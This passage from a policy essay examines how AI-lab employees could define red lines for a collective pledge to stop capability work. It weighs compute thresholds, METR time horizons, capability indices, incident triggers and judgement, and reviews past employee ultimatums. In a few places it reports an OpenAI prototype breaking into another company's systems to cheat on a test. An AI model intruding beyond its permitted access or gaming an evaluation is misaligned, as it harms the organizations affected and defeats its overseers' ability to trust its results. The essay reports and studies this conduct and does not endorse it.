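However, the uncertainty in these experiments was about how much the group had to contribute. The equivalent for a pledge is how many employees must stop before the lab gives in, and a hard line doesn't settle that. The players never had to judge whether someone had crossed a red line, and they faced no opponent who could respond to their plans. The experiments do support the more limited point that people who would contribute their share if they knew it would count often won't when they are unsure. A signatory who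 doubts that colleagues will recognize a crossing has a similar reason to hold back, though no one appears to have run the experiment with that kind of doubt.

### Choosing something to measure

California faces a similar drafting problem. Each year from January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Pledge drafters want the same qualities in a red line, which must also still be meaningful when the lab reaches it.

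Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, add that a definition should hold up when companies relabel their work, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than let real capability work go uncounted. That preference is sensible for sorting computer time, where a mistake wastes some of a lab's budget, but harder to accept in a pledge, where people can lose their jobs over a mistake.

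| Measure | Who produces the figure | Main source of error | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The lab, with rough estimates from outsiders | Outsiders can be wrong by a factor of several | Within a year or two |
| Task time horizon | METR, for public models | Too few long tasks | Within months |
| Composite capability index | Epoch AI, or the lab for unreleased models | Several points either way | Within months |
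| Named dangerous ability | Usually the lab | Small trials that need interpretation | Slowly, until models have the ability |
| Security incident | The lab, the victim or an investigator | Concealment, and disputes over severity | Hardly at all |
| Missed publication | Anyone who looks | Very little | When the law changes |

### What a line at 10^26 would have missed

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It looks like an ideal hard line because a lab knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. SB 53 also defines the total as the compute for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes.

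On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models fall below the line even by California's way of counting.

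If Anthropic employees had signed this section's opening clause in January 2026, most of the company's releases that year would not have triggered it, however dangerous they were. Anthropic hasn't said which models used more than 10^26 operations in training. In a comment at *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models were above that level and that several Opus models, probably including Claude Opus 4.6, were below it. If so, the pledge would have covered Anthropic's largest models but missed Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trouble showing was still below its threshold for automated AI research.

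Outsiders could not have corrected this. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of its Opus 4 models, which would have put them well over the line. Signatories who relied on that estimate would have stopped work even though, by Anthropic's count, the models probably never crossed it.

The problem is likely to get worse. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. It would still need enormous amounts of computing power for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, but experiments don't count toward any one model's total.

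Drafters could lower the number. Anthropic has argued since June that the legal threshold should be 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier example of normal progress, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need a tenth as many in about 2.1 years. So a line at 10^25 would delay the same problem by roughly two years, and it would cover many weaker models in the meantime. A pledge could instead divide its limit by three each year, but the signatories would then have to agree on a forecast of algorithmic progress.

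A fixed line could also limit the share of a lab's computing power that goes to capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload and disclose this share. In their example, it is 66% without restraint and 20% with it. They concede that their basic method is vulnerable to cheating, but argue that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%. A limit on this share would apply even if every training run were small, but it would need an auditing system that the labs have not yet built.

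OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based instead on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss is better. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses, but not the effects of reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and the later o3 had a loss of 0.902. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. A line at 0.89 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Loss also depends on the text a lab tests with, so employees at two labs couldn't simply adopt the same number.

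### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the nonprofit METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Most employees could understand a trigger based on this measure, such as "my lab trains a model with a time horizon of 40 hours".

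Progress would soon overtake such a line. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. The January 2026 AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

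At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Public models would pass 40 hours, a working week, about two months after METR's report (3.6 × log₂(40/27) ≈ 2.0), and 160 hours, roughly a working month, after about nine months. If employees wanted a line that the lab would take a year to reach, they would have to set it near 270 hours.

METR would struggle to measure a horizon that long. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of work and cost over $1 million. METR says in the title of its November report that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

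The error can be large even for shorter tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. At today's pace, models take more than a year to improve by that much. If the pledge had used METR's central estimate, signatories would at least have had a single number to act on, though it could easily have been wrong.

METR also revises its test as it learns more. Early in 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, notes that METR's estimate of the speed of progress rose as a result. A pledge therefore has to name the version of the test, just as a pledge tied to a safety policy has to name the version of the policy. If METR stops running that version, the red line can no longer be triggered.

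### Composite capability indices

Epoch AI, a research group independent of the labs, combines many benchmarks into a single score in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, so a lab can't stay under the line by doing badly on one test.

The score comes with a margin of error. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A pledge with a line at 155 would not have been triggered, although the model's true score might well have been above 155. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 in November and its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is about as wide as the range for Gemini 3 Pro. The two versions of the index may not be exactly comparable, but if a line falls between the scores of two successive models, noise could easily determine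 whether the pledge is triggered.

Who runs the tests also matters. In September Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8, higher than any model it had released by early December. A pledge that relied on scores for public models would have missed it. Anthropic chose to publish these results, and it tested its own models under their best internal settings but OpenAI's under publicly available settings.

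A given score is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A small rise in a score could accompany a huge gain in real ability, or almost none. A hard line avoids part of this problem, since applying it only requires knowing whether a model is above or below it. But signatories must first decide where to put the line, and an index does not show which score is dangerous. Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the recent acceleration is clearest in programming and mathematics, so a rising score is weaker evidence of gains in other abilities.

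### Naming the danger itself

Employees who worry about biological weapons could write a line about those instead of general ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a kind of trial in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack. Testers compare the success rates of novices who have access to the model with those of novices who don't.

This comes much closer to measuring what signatories fear, but small trials leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 8 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 20 succeed without it. The model seems to add 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +48. The statement "The model gives novices significant help" could be true or false on that evidence. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, has warned that evaluations of dangerous abilities are "not on track" for the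 role they are supposed to play in policies.

The lab usually runs or commissions these trials, so the signatories control the wording of the line but not the evidence. Outside testers don't fully solve this. METR had unusual access to data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to interpret it. An employee could adopt METR's conclusion as the trigger, but couldn't check it from the published report.

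A red line based on a named ability goes out of date more slowly than one based on a benchmark score, because the ability stays dangerous however good models become. But such a line can be triggered only once. After models have the ability, drafters need a different line, perhaps one about whether the lab keeps its safeguards in place.

### Incidents and missing documents

A line can also refer to an event, such as "One of my lab's models enters another organization's computer systems without permission." This line needs no benchmark, and it would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed that incident, and METR later published its own investigation, so signatories would have had more than one account to consult.

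Using the law to define the triggering event would have been a mistake in this case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. The law is strictest about physical danger, giving a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (LexBlog). A pledge triggered by "any incident reportable under SB 53" would have had a clear definition and an outside authority, but by the state's reading it would not have covered one of the year's most alarming events.

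The broader wording has the opposite problem, because it would also trigger if a model happened to enter a badly configured server and left without doing anything. To exclude harmless cases, drafters have to define harm. A line based on incidents also triggers late, since the model has already done something dangerous by then.

A missing document is easier to verify than any of these. Besides a safety framework, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report for each model they release. Anyone can check whether a report exists on the day of release, and the lab can't remove the duty by editing its own policy. But a California State Assembly analysis of the bill notes that it sets no particular standards for what these documents must contain. A lab could avoid this trigger by publishing a report with little in it, or by keeping a dangerous model in-house and publishing nothing.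 The trigger is best for catching a lab that has stopped cooperating with outsiders altogether.

### Does it matter that the number is arbitrary?

A model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations is no safer than one trained with slightly more, so it may seem unreasonable to risk a career over the difference.

Schelling would answer that noon is also an arbitrary time to meet, yet people choose it. A group that debates whether the evidence better supports 7 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^25 may never agree, or may reopen the argument when the lab gets close to the line. A round number is easier to settle on and defend, and signatories can use it without claiming that the danger starts there. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26, so employees at different labs already know it.

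This reply works for the exact position of the line, but not for the choice of measure. Meeting at noon is no worse than meeting at one, but signatories could lose their jobs over a false alarm, so they have to believe that crossing the line still has something to do with danger. If a lab can build its most dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, doing so won't trigger the pledge, and the pledge won't deter it, however well the signatories coordinate. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a line based on compute per training run is already close to failing this way at Anthropic.

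Drafters who still want a number could give it an expiry date. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a line might lapse after six months unless the signatories choose a new one. That keeps the number relevant, but it also gives signatories a regular chance to drop out, and a lab that knows the date can wait for the line to lapse. It makes sense to pair any expiring number with a line about an incident, which doesn't need renewing.

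## The third view: judge each case when it comes

Signatories would have to renew an expiring number every few months, and a line about incidents covers only the incidents its drafters thought of. People who hold the third view would write no such list. Each signatory promises to look at what the lab has done and decide whether it is bad enough:

> I will stop capability work if I judge that my lab has taken a serious and avoidable risk of catastrophe.

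This is a soft line, like Hatfield-Dodds's condition that he would resign if he came to think Anthropic was on net bad for the world.

The best argument for this view is that a drafter in January 2026 would have struggled to foresee that, within the year, Anthropic would delete its general promise to pause, an OpenAI prototype would break into another company to cheat on a test, and most of Anthropic's new models would need fewer than 10^26 operations. Good judgement can reduce both missed crossings and false alarms. A signatory with a soft line could have weighed each of these events when it came, and could also have ignored a round of tests that finished three days late.

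### What rules and standards cost

Soft lines are standards and hard lines are rules. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to decide in advance what counts, while standards take more work to use, because people have to decide each time. Standards therefore suit events that are rare and unlike one another, while rules suit recurring ones.

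Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 5 hours to apply to each event, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and 60 to apply. The standard takes less time in total if there is one event (80 hours versus 105), but more if there are two (140 versus 110). The table also shows what happens when the events vary, when many people have to judge, and when the lab uses the red line to plan.

| Situation | Hours with a rule | Hours with a standard |
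|---|---|---|
| One event | 105 | 80 |
| Two events of the same kind | 110 | 140 |
| One event, after drafting separate rules for ten kinds | 1,005 | 80 |
| One event that 300 signatories each judge alone | 1,600 | 18,020 |
| A lab checking its plans every month for two years | 220 | 1,460 |

A pledge will probably be triggered at most once, and nobody knows what kind of event will trigger it. Both points strongly favor a standard, applied when the case arises, over a numerical threshold set in advance. But a standard requires every signatory to reach a judgement. If 300 signatories each spend 60 hours on that, the total is 18,000 hours, far more than they would need to look up a number.

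The last row matters more. A lab deciding whether to comply applies the line every time it plans a training run, loosens a safeguard or gives a model more access to its systems. The lab spends those hours, so signatories may not care about them, but they should care about the effect on the lab's behavior. Kaplow concludes that when people can easily work out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that gets its content later. A manager who can't tell what the staff would call reckless might stay well away from anything doubtful, which the signatories would welcome, but might also assume that they will put up with one more step.

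Kaplow also separates whether a line is fixed in advance from how detailed it is. A single compute limit is fixed and crude. Drafters who find it too crude could set different limits for training, experiments and internal use and still settle everything beforehand, but they would spend more time drafting for situations that may never arise.

### Karnofsky's argument against early commitments

A rule written too early can do harm as well as waste time. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes how he thinks this happened at Anthropic. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. He calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its drafters anticipated the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't.

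Anthropic's earlier policy set safeguards based on an abstract view of what would keep risk low, without establishing whether the company could build them. People generally took it to mean that models past the higher thresholds would need protection against theft by government-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would have a similar effect. Staff could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

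The policy also made it harder to assess risk honestly, because Anthropic would have to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of those thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. GovAI points out that using the old policy's escape clause about careless rivals would also have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot.

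Karnofsky's other objection is that the evidence may never clearly show when to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and he thinks a company that paused there would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

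He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause and has a private document on the circumstances that would call for one. Those circumstances depend on things like the political climate and who would find the evidence convincing, and he has very low confidence that he could turn them into workable conditions.

However, he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and he thinks they did so because the policy had made the goal public and the leadership supported it. The goal was ambitious but turned out to be achievable, which suggests that a hard line works better when the lab can realistically avoid crossing it. Employees could reasonably demand that their lab keep its filters for weapons requests switched on. If they demand security that no company can yet build, they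 are in effect demanding a pause, and should probably say so.

Karnofsky was also writing about a promise that penalized the company for its own findings. A pledge would recreate that pressure if it relied on the lab to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since managers would know that the declaration would make their researchers stop work. A line based on METR's measurements would create less pressure. A soft line wouldn't remove the pressure either, because managers would still know that alarming results could cause a stoppage, but no single finding would decide whether one happened.

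### The replies

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the forum user aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the pressure he described. If the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate danger, that is a reason to doubt whether the company can govern itself. Removing the threat of a pause ends the temptation, but it also leaves Anthropic free to deploy unsafe models. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to draw red lines, aysja argued, nobody can develop the technology safely, so the difficulty of measuring risk is no reason to give up on red lines.

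Karnofsky answered that he had meant a psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit a mistake, and that executives had not imposed it. Even if this clears the executives, it should still concern anyone who favors soft lines, which depend on employees who can resist this kind of pressure.

Another commenter compared the old policy to nuclear deterrence. After a first strike, retaliation only adds to the destruction, so a country that waits until then to decide has good reason not to retaliate. Its threat works only if the enemy believes it will retaliate anyway. By the same reasoning, a pause was always going to look unattractive in the middle of a race, and the purpose of promising one was to influence rivals beforehand. The commenter wasn't sure that even a credible promise from Anthropic would have prevented the race.

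This objection is more serious for a pledge than for a company's policy. Suppose the lab has already trained the dangerous model. A signatory who wonders whether stopping now would do any good may honestly answer no, because the model exists and other labs are close behind. A lab that expects its staff to reason like this has little to fear from them. The clause at the start of this section can help because it has signatories judge whether the lab *has taken* a serious risk, a question they can answer even when it is too late to undo the damage. Having them judge whether a stoppage would be worthwhile would invite every signatory to reconsider the promise itself.

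In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long reply to the rewrite, thezvi defends the public anger that Karnofsky found frustrating. The prospect of that anger was the only thing enforcing the commitments, so a company that stops making commitments because of it gives up that enforcement. But thezvi also has more hope for a lab that takes a particular stand now than for one that promises to take it later. That is close to the third view, and later events gave it some support. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November came from its executives' judgement rather than any clause in its policy, although the same executives can end it whenever they like.

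Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, felt something like grief for the original policy, with its precise thresholds and automatic consequences. But he considers it a bad approach, partly because sensible thresholds proved extremely hard to specify years in advance. Employees drafting a pledge could avoid looking that far ahead by rewriting it every six months, which would greatly weaken Karnofsky's and Thomas's objection but not the objection about the grey zone.

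### Judging your own employer

Employees who apply a soft line have a lot to lose if they decide it has been crossed, most obviously their pay and stock. Habryka has said that the senior Anthropic staff who defended the old policy to its critics are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and often billions.

Planning to give the money away does not remove the problem. One commenter on Karnofsky's post described how a generous employee might reason. Anthropic's staff have pledged much of their wealth to charity, and their donations might increase annual spending on AI safety about tenfold. A successful stock market listing would protect those donations, so it might be worth softening the company's public positions to help the listing succeed. The commenter did not endorse this argument, which a conscientious person could easily believe, and warned that anyone who held the stock should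 worry about bias in making it.

Loyalty can have a similar effect. Thomas concedes that in 2023 and 2024 many Anthropic employees presented the company's commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. The early versions were so ambiguous that some employees may simply have misread them, though the misreading favored their employer.

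Some judgements would not bend this way. A commenter who appears to work at Anthropic thought that at least a dozen colleagues would quit and blow the whistle if the company hid evidence of danger to prevent regulation. That prediction makes sense without a definition of "hiding evidence". Soft lines are probably most reliable for conduct this blatant.

Case-by-case judgments are least reliable when a lab gets worse gradually. Chris Painter of METR worried that moving away from fixed thresholds could cause "frog-boiling", in which danger slowly increases and no single moment sets off an alarm. Suppose a lab reduces human review of its models' internal activity by 10% every quarter. Few people would give up a career over any one of these cuts, but after two years only 43% of the original review would be left (0.9^8). The seventh cut would have crossed a hard line set at half the original level.

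The visa holder and the colleague would stop work at different times, and in a large group such differences could prevent a real stoppage. Suppose 200 people have signed, and each week for 20 weeks, ten of them become convinced that the lab has crossed the line and stop work. If the lab can replace or reassign ten people a week, it never faces a real stoppage, even though every signatory eventually keeps the promise. In practice it would probably go worse, because people who see only ten colleagues stop may decide to wait.

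### Making judgement more dependable

Signatories can agree in advance to disregard certain considerations, as Hatfield-Dodds did with his pay and pledged donations. A joint pledge could also rule out the arguments that the damage is already done or that the signatory can achieve more by staying at the lab.

Excluding "our competitors are doing the same" would be much more controversial. Karnofsky believes that responsible companies shouldn't slow down when others won't, and an employee who agrees with him couldn't honestly sign a pledge that ruled out this reason. No one can check what a colleague privately took into account, so a list of exclusions mainly helps honest people notice when they are making excuses.

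A second remedy is to require a written judgement on fixed dates. On the first working day of each quarter, say, every signatory would answer the same question in writing. They would compare the lab with a description of its practices from the day they signed, instead of with the previous quarter. That comparison would reveal the loss of more than half the human review. Fixed dates also mean that signatories decide at the same time. In the example of the 200 signatories, if everyone made a judgement at the end of week 10, 100 people would be ready to stop on the same day. The drawback is that those who were convinced in the first week would have kept working for nine more.

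There is some evidence that writing helps. Karnofsky worked on a report explaining why Anthropic believed its safeguards met its own standard, and he found that writing it showed the company where its weakest points were. Later, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. But Anthropic wrote the report for its board and the public. A signatory who writes a private note doesn't have to explain it to anyone, so signatories would probably need to read one another's answers.

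Drafters can also attach examples of what would and would not count, as Hatfield-Dodds did only after the argument had started. Five or six examples take little time to write and would cut the 60 hours it takes to apply the standard. The lab can also learn from them roughly where the line is. A private list like Karnofsky's can remind its author what they once considered unacceptable, but it can't deter a lab that has never seen it. That is one reason for Karnofsky to publish his list, as Habryka has urged him to do.

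### A pledge with no condition on conduct

Habryka thinks the attempt to tie restrictions to future findings has failed altogether. He wrote under Karnofsky's post that "There are no ifs, there are also no thens", and he wants campaigners to push for laws that restrict AI development immediately. Employees could similarly leave the lab's conduct out of the trigger.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, the LessWrong proposal from May 2026, does this. Each signatory would promise to stop capability work for at least K months once at least N employees at every frontier lab had signed. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal leaves N and K open until a survey of lab employees shows what they would accept. Signatories could keep the promise by taking unpaid leave, walking out, or coming to work and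 doing only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, with the labs' names hidden, so that signatories could see how close the trigger was.

This solves several problems. The triggering event is a count, the website provides the evidence, and the stoppage ends after K months. Nobody has to determine what a lab did, so employees' biases about their employer can't distort that judgment. A lab also can't avoid the trigger by keeping a model in-house or rewriting its policy.

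But the lab can't avoid the stoppage by changing its conduct. A trigger that depends only on signatures is about as likely to fire whether or not the lab crosses a red line, so *a* and *b* in the earlier formula are nearly equal and the pledge deters almost nothing. The proposal aims instead to slow the race for a while and to get the attention of the public and governments, and it could do both without changing how any lab behaves beforehand.

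The lab's conduct would still have some influence, because employees alarmed by their lab are more likely to sign. But every lab has to reach N, so if one lab earned its employees' trust and few of them signed, there would be no stoppage at any lab, including the most reckless one. Management could also hold the number down by discouraging people from signing, which might be easier than improving the lab's conduct.

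The proposal itself raises the question of whether the condition should be different. One possibility is to use both conditions, so that the promise becomes binding when enough people have signed, and work stops only if a lab then crosses a red line. That would restore the deterrent, but also the problem of describing the red line.

### What divides the three views

Whether to base the trigger on the lab's policy, a fixed line or a signatory's judgement depends on whether employees can see that a line has been crossed, who decides that it has, how the lab could avoid the trigger, and how long the trigger takes to fire.

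| Point | The lab's own policy | A fixed line | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Good for skipped procedures, poor for weak safeguards | Good if someone outside the lab publishes the figure | Each signatory sees part of the evidence |
| Adjudication | The lab interprets its own promises | Whoever produces the figure | Each signatory, unless they agree on someone else |
| Avoidance | Rewrite or reinterpret the promise | Stay just below the line, or do what it fails to measure | Move in small steps |
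| Delay | Until a breach comes to light | Until the figure comes out | Until enough people are convinced |

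## Conditions set in past employee ultimatums

Employees at Google and OpenAI have confronted their employers over projects, contracts and decisions since at least 2018. Few promised to act if a specific condition was met, as signatories of a pledge would. But they all had to state what the company must do or stop doing, so their disputes are the best available evidence of which conditions people can later agree were met or not. The useful details of each dispute are what exactly the employees asked for, whether outsiders could check it, when it was due, who judged the company's response, and what happened.

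### Google, 2018 to 2020

In April 2018, Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". About 4,000 employees eventually signed the letter. They wanted Google to cancel its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyze drone footage, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They set no deadline and did not say what they would do if Google refused, though about a dozen people resigned.

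The outcome of the contract was easy to check. Google announced that June that it would let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, as employees had asked, but few people argued about the difference. The demand for a policy was harder to judge. Google published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance but allowed other military work, and people could disagree about whether that work was "warfare technology". Google gave up the contract for good, but it dropped the limits on future work in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing them (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

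Later in 2018, employees learned that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Several hundred signed a public letter asking the company to drop it. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones proposed a fund to support colleagues who went on strike or resigned, and people pledged more than $100,000 within hours. The red line was roughly Google launching Dragonfly without proper approval from its security and privacy reviewers.

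The Dragonfly strike threat came closer to a real trigger than anything in the Maven letter, because it had an event, an action to follow it, and people whose approval would settle the matter. Outsiders would have seen a launch, but only insiders could have known whether the review was genuine, and the reviewers worked for the managers they were supposed to check. The trigger was never tested because Google didn't launch Dragonfly, and in July 2019 the company told a Senate committee that it had ended the project. The strike threat may have contributed to that decision, as may objections from Google's privacy staff and from politicians in Washington.

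Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, set conditions for staying at the company during a dispute in December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Her conditions included being told who had criticised the paper and exactly what they had said. She said that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave.

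Google declined, so nobody disputed whether it had met the conditions. The dispute was over whether Gebru had resigned. A manager wrote back that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had decided to resign, while Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. She had expected to discuss a departure date after a holiday, and because she had not set one, Google chose it. A pledge could prevent this by stating when the action is due and that nobody has resigned before then.

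### OpenAI's board, 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as its chairman, and Brockman then quit. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter to the board, and eventually more than 700 of about 770 did. They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, and that they would do so "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and it reinstated Altman and Brockman.

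These conditions were public acts by named people that outsiders could check in the news. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Brockman also returned, and the dispute ended.

Yet the company had not met the conditions as written. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on the board, and Brockman returned to his job but not to his board seat. If "all current board members" was meant literally, the signatories should have left for Microsoft. Hardly anyone seems to have thought so, because they had the chief executive they wanted and had written only that they "may choose to resign". Small departures from a pledge's wording matter less when the people who wrote it also decide whether it was met and like the result. They would matter more if the signatories were evenly split over going back to work.

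### The Pentagon contracts, 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the evening of Friday, February 27, to agree. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They set no deadline of their own and named no consequence if their leaders did not comply.

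OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that Friday. A few hours earlier, Altman had told employees that the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026).

Whether OpenAI had "refused" depends on which part of the contract one reads. The excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permit "all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had rejected. They also forbid the Pentagon from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore doesn't cover weapons for which no such requirement exists. OpenAI answers that it provides its models only through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. It also says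 the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change later. On March 2, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers.

A signatory at OpenAI could reasonably have concluded either that the company had kept both red lines or that it had accepted the Pentagon's demand and added some reassuring language. OpenAI wrote that it could "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, but most employees have no access to classified systems and would have to trust the company.

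Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the deal without settling that question. In a post quoted by The Minaret (2026), she called surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". An employee can more easily judge whether a company rushed a decision than predict what the military will do with a model. Altman later called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*), more or less conceding that it was rushed.

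At Google, more than 100 AI employees had meanwhile written to Dean, by then the company's chief scientist, with similar red lines. They asked him to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed them, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*. Dean publicly backed Anthropic's position and signed a legal brief supporting its lawsuit. Even though the request was addressed to one person, his colleagues could not tell whether he had done everything in his power, because most of what a chief scientist can do to stop a contract happens in private conversations.

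By April, more than 600 Google employees had signed a letter with a simpler request, urging Pichai to refuse all classified work. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes their reason, that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Since they could not observe how the military would use the models, they objected to the contract that would make those uses possible.

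Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on the day of the letter, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). By the next day, it was publicly clear that Google had rejected the demand.

People still disagree about whether the same contract crosses the narrower red lines in the letter to Dean. Under the contract, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock explains that this wording makes such uses unwelcome but not a breach of contract. Google also has no veto over lawful military decisions and has agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A company spokesperson nevertheless said that Google remained committed to the principle that AI should not be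 used for such surveillance or weapons.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's UK staff have made demands of both kinds. Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts* reports that 98% of Communication Workers Union members at the company supported unionizing in an April vote. That figure covers only union members, while the union would represent more than 1,000 London staff. In May the workers asked Google to recognize their union and Unite, and gave it ten days to reply.

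Google refused but offered talks through ACAS, the UK's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. In November, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee to trigger a ballot, Bot Mutiny reported. The demand for recognition has most of what a usable trigger needs, including a yes-or-no outcome, a deadline for Google's reply, and an outside body that can legally take over if Google refuses.

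The workers' other aims are less well defined. Middle East Eye reports that they want Israel and the US military to stop using Google's AI, and want Google to restore the commitment it dropped in 2025. Anyone could check whether the old wording was back on Google's website, but nobody outside the two militaries could easily confirm that they had stopped using the models.

### The weapons pledge and Jeff Dean

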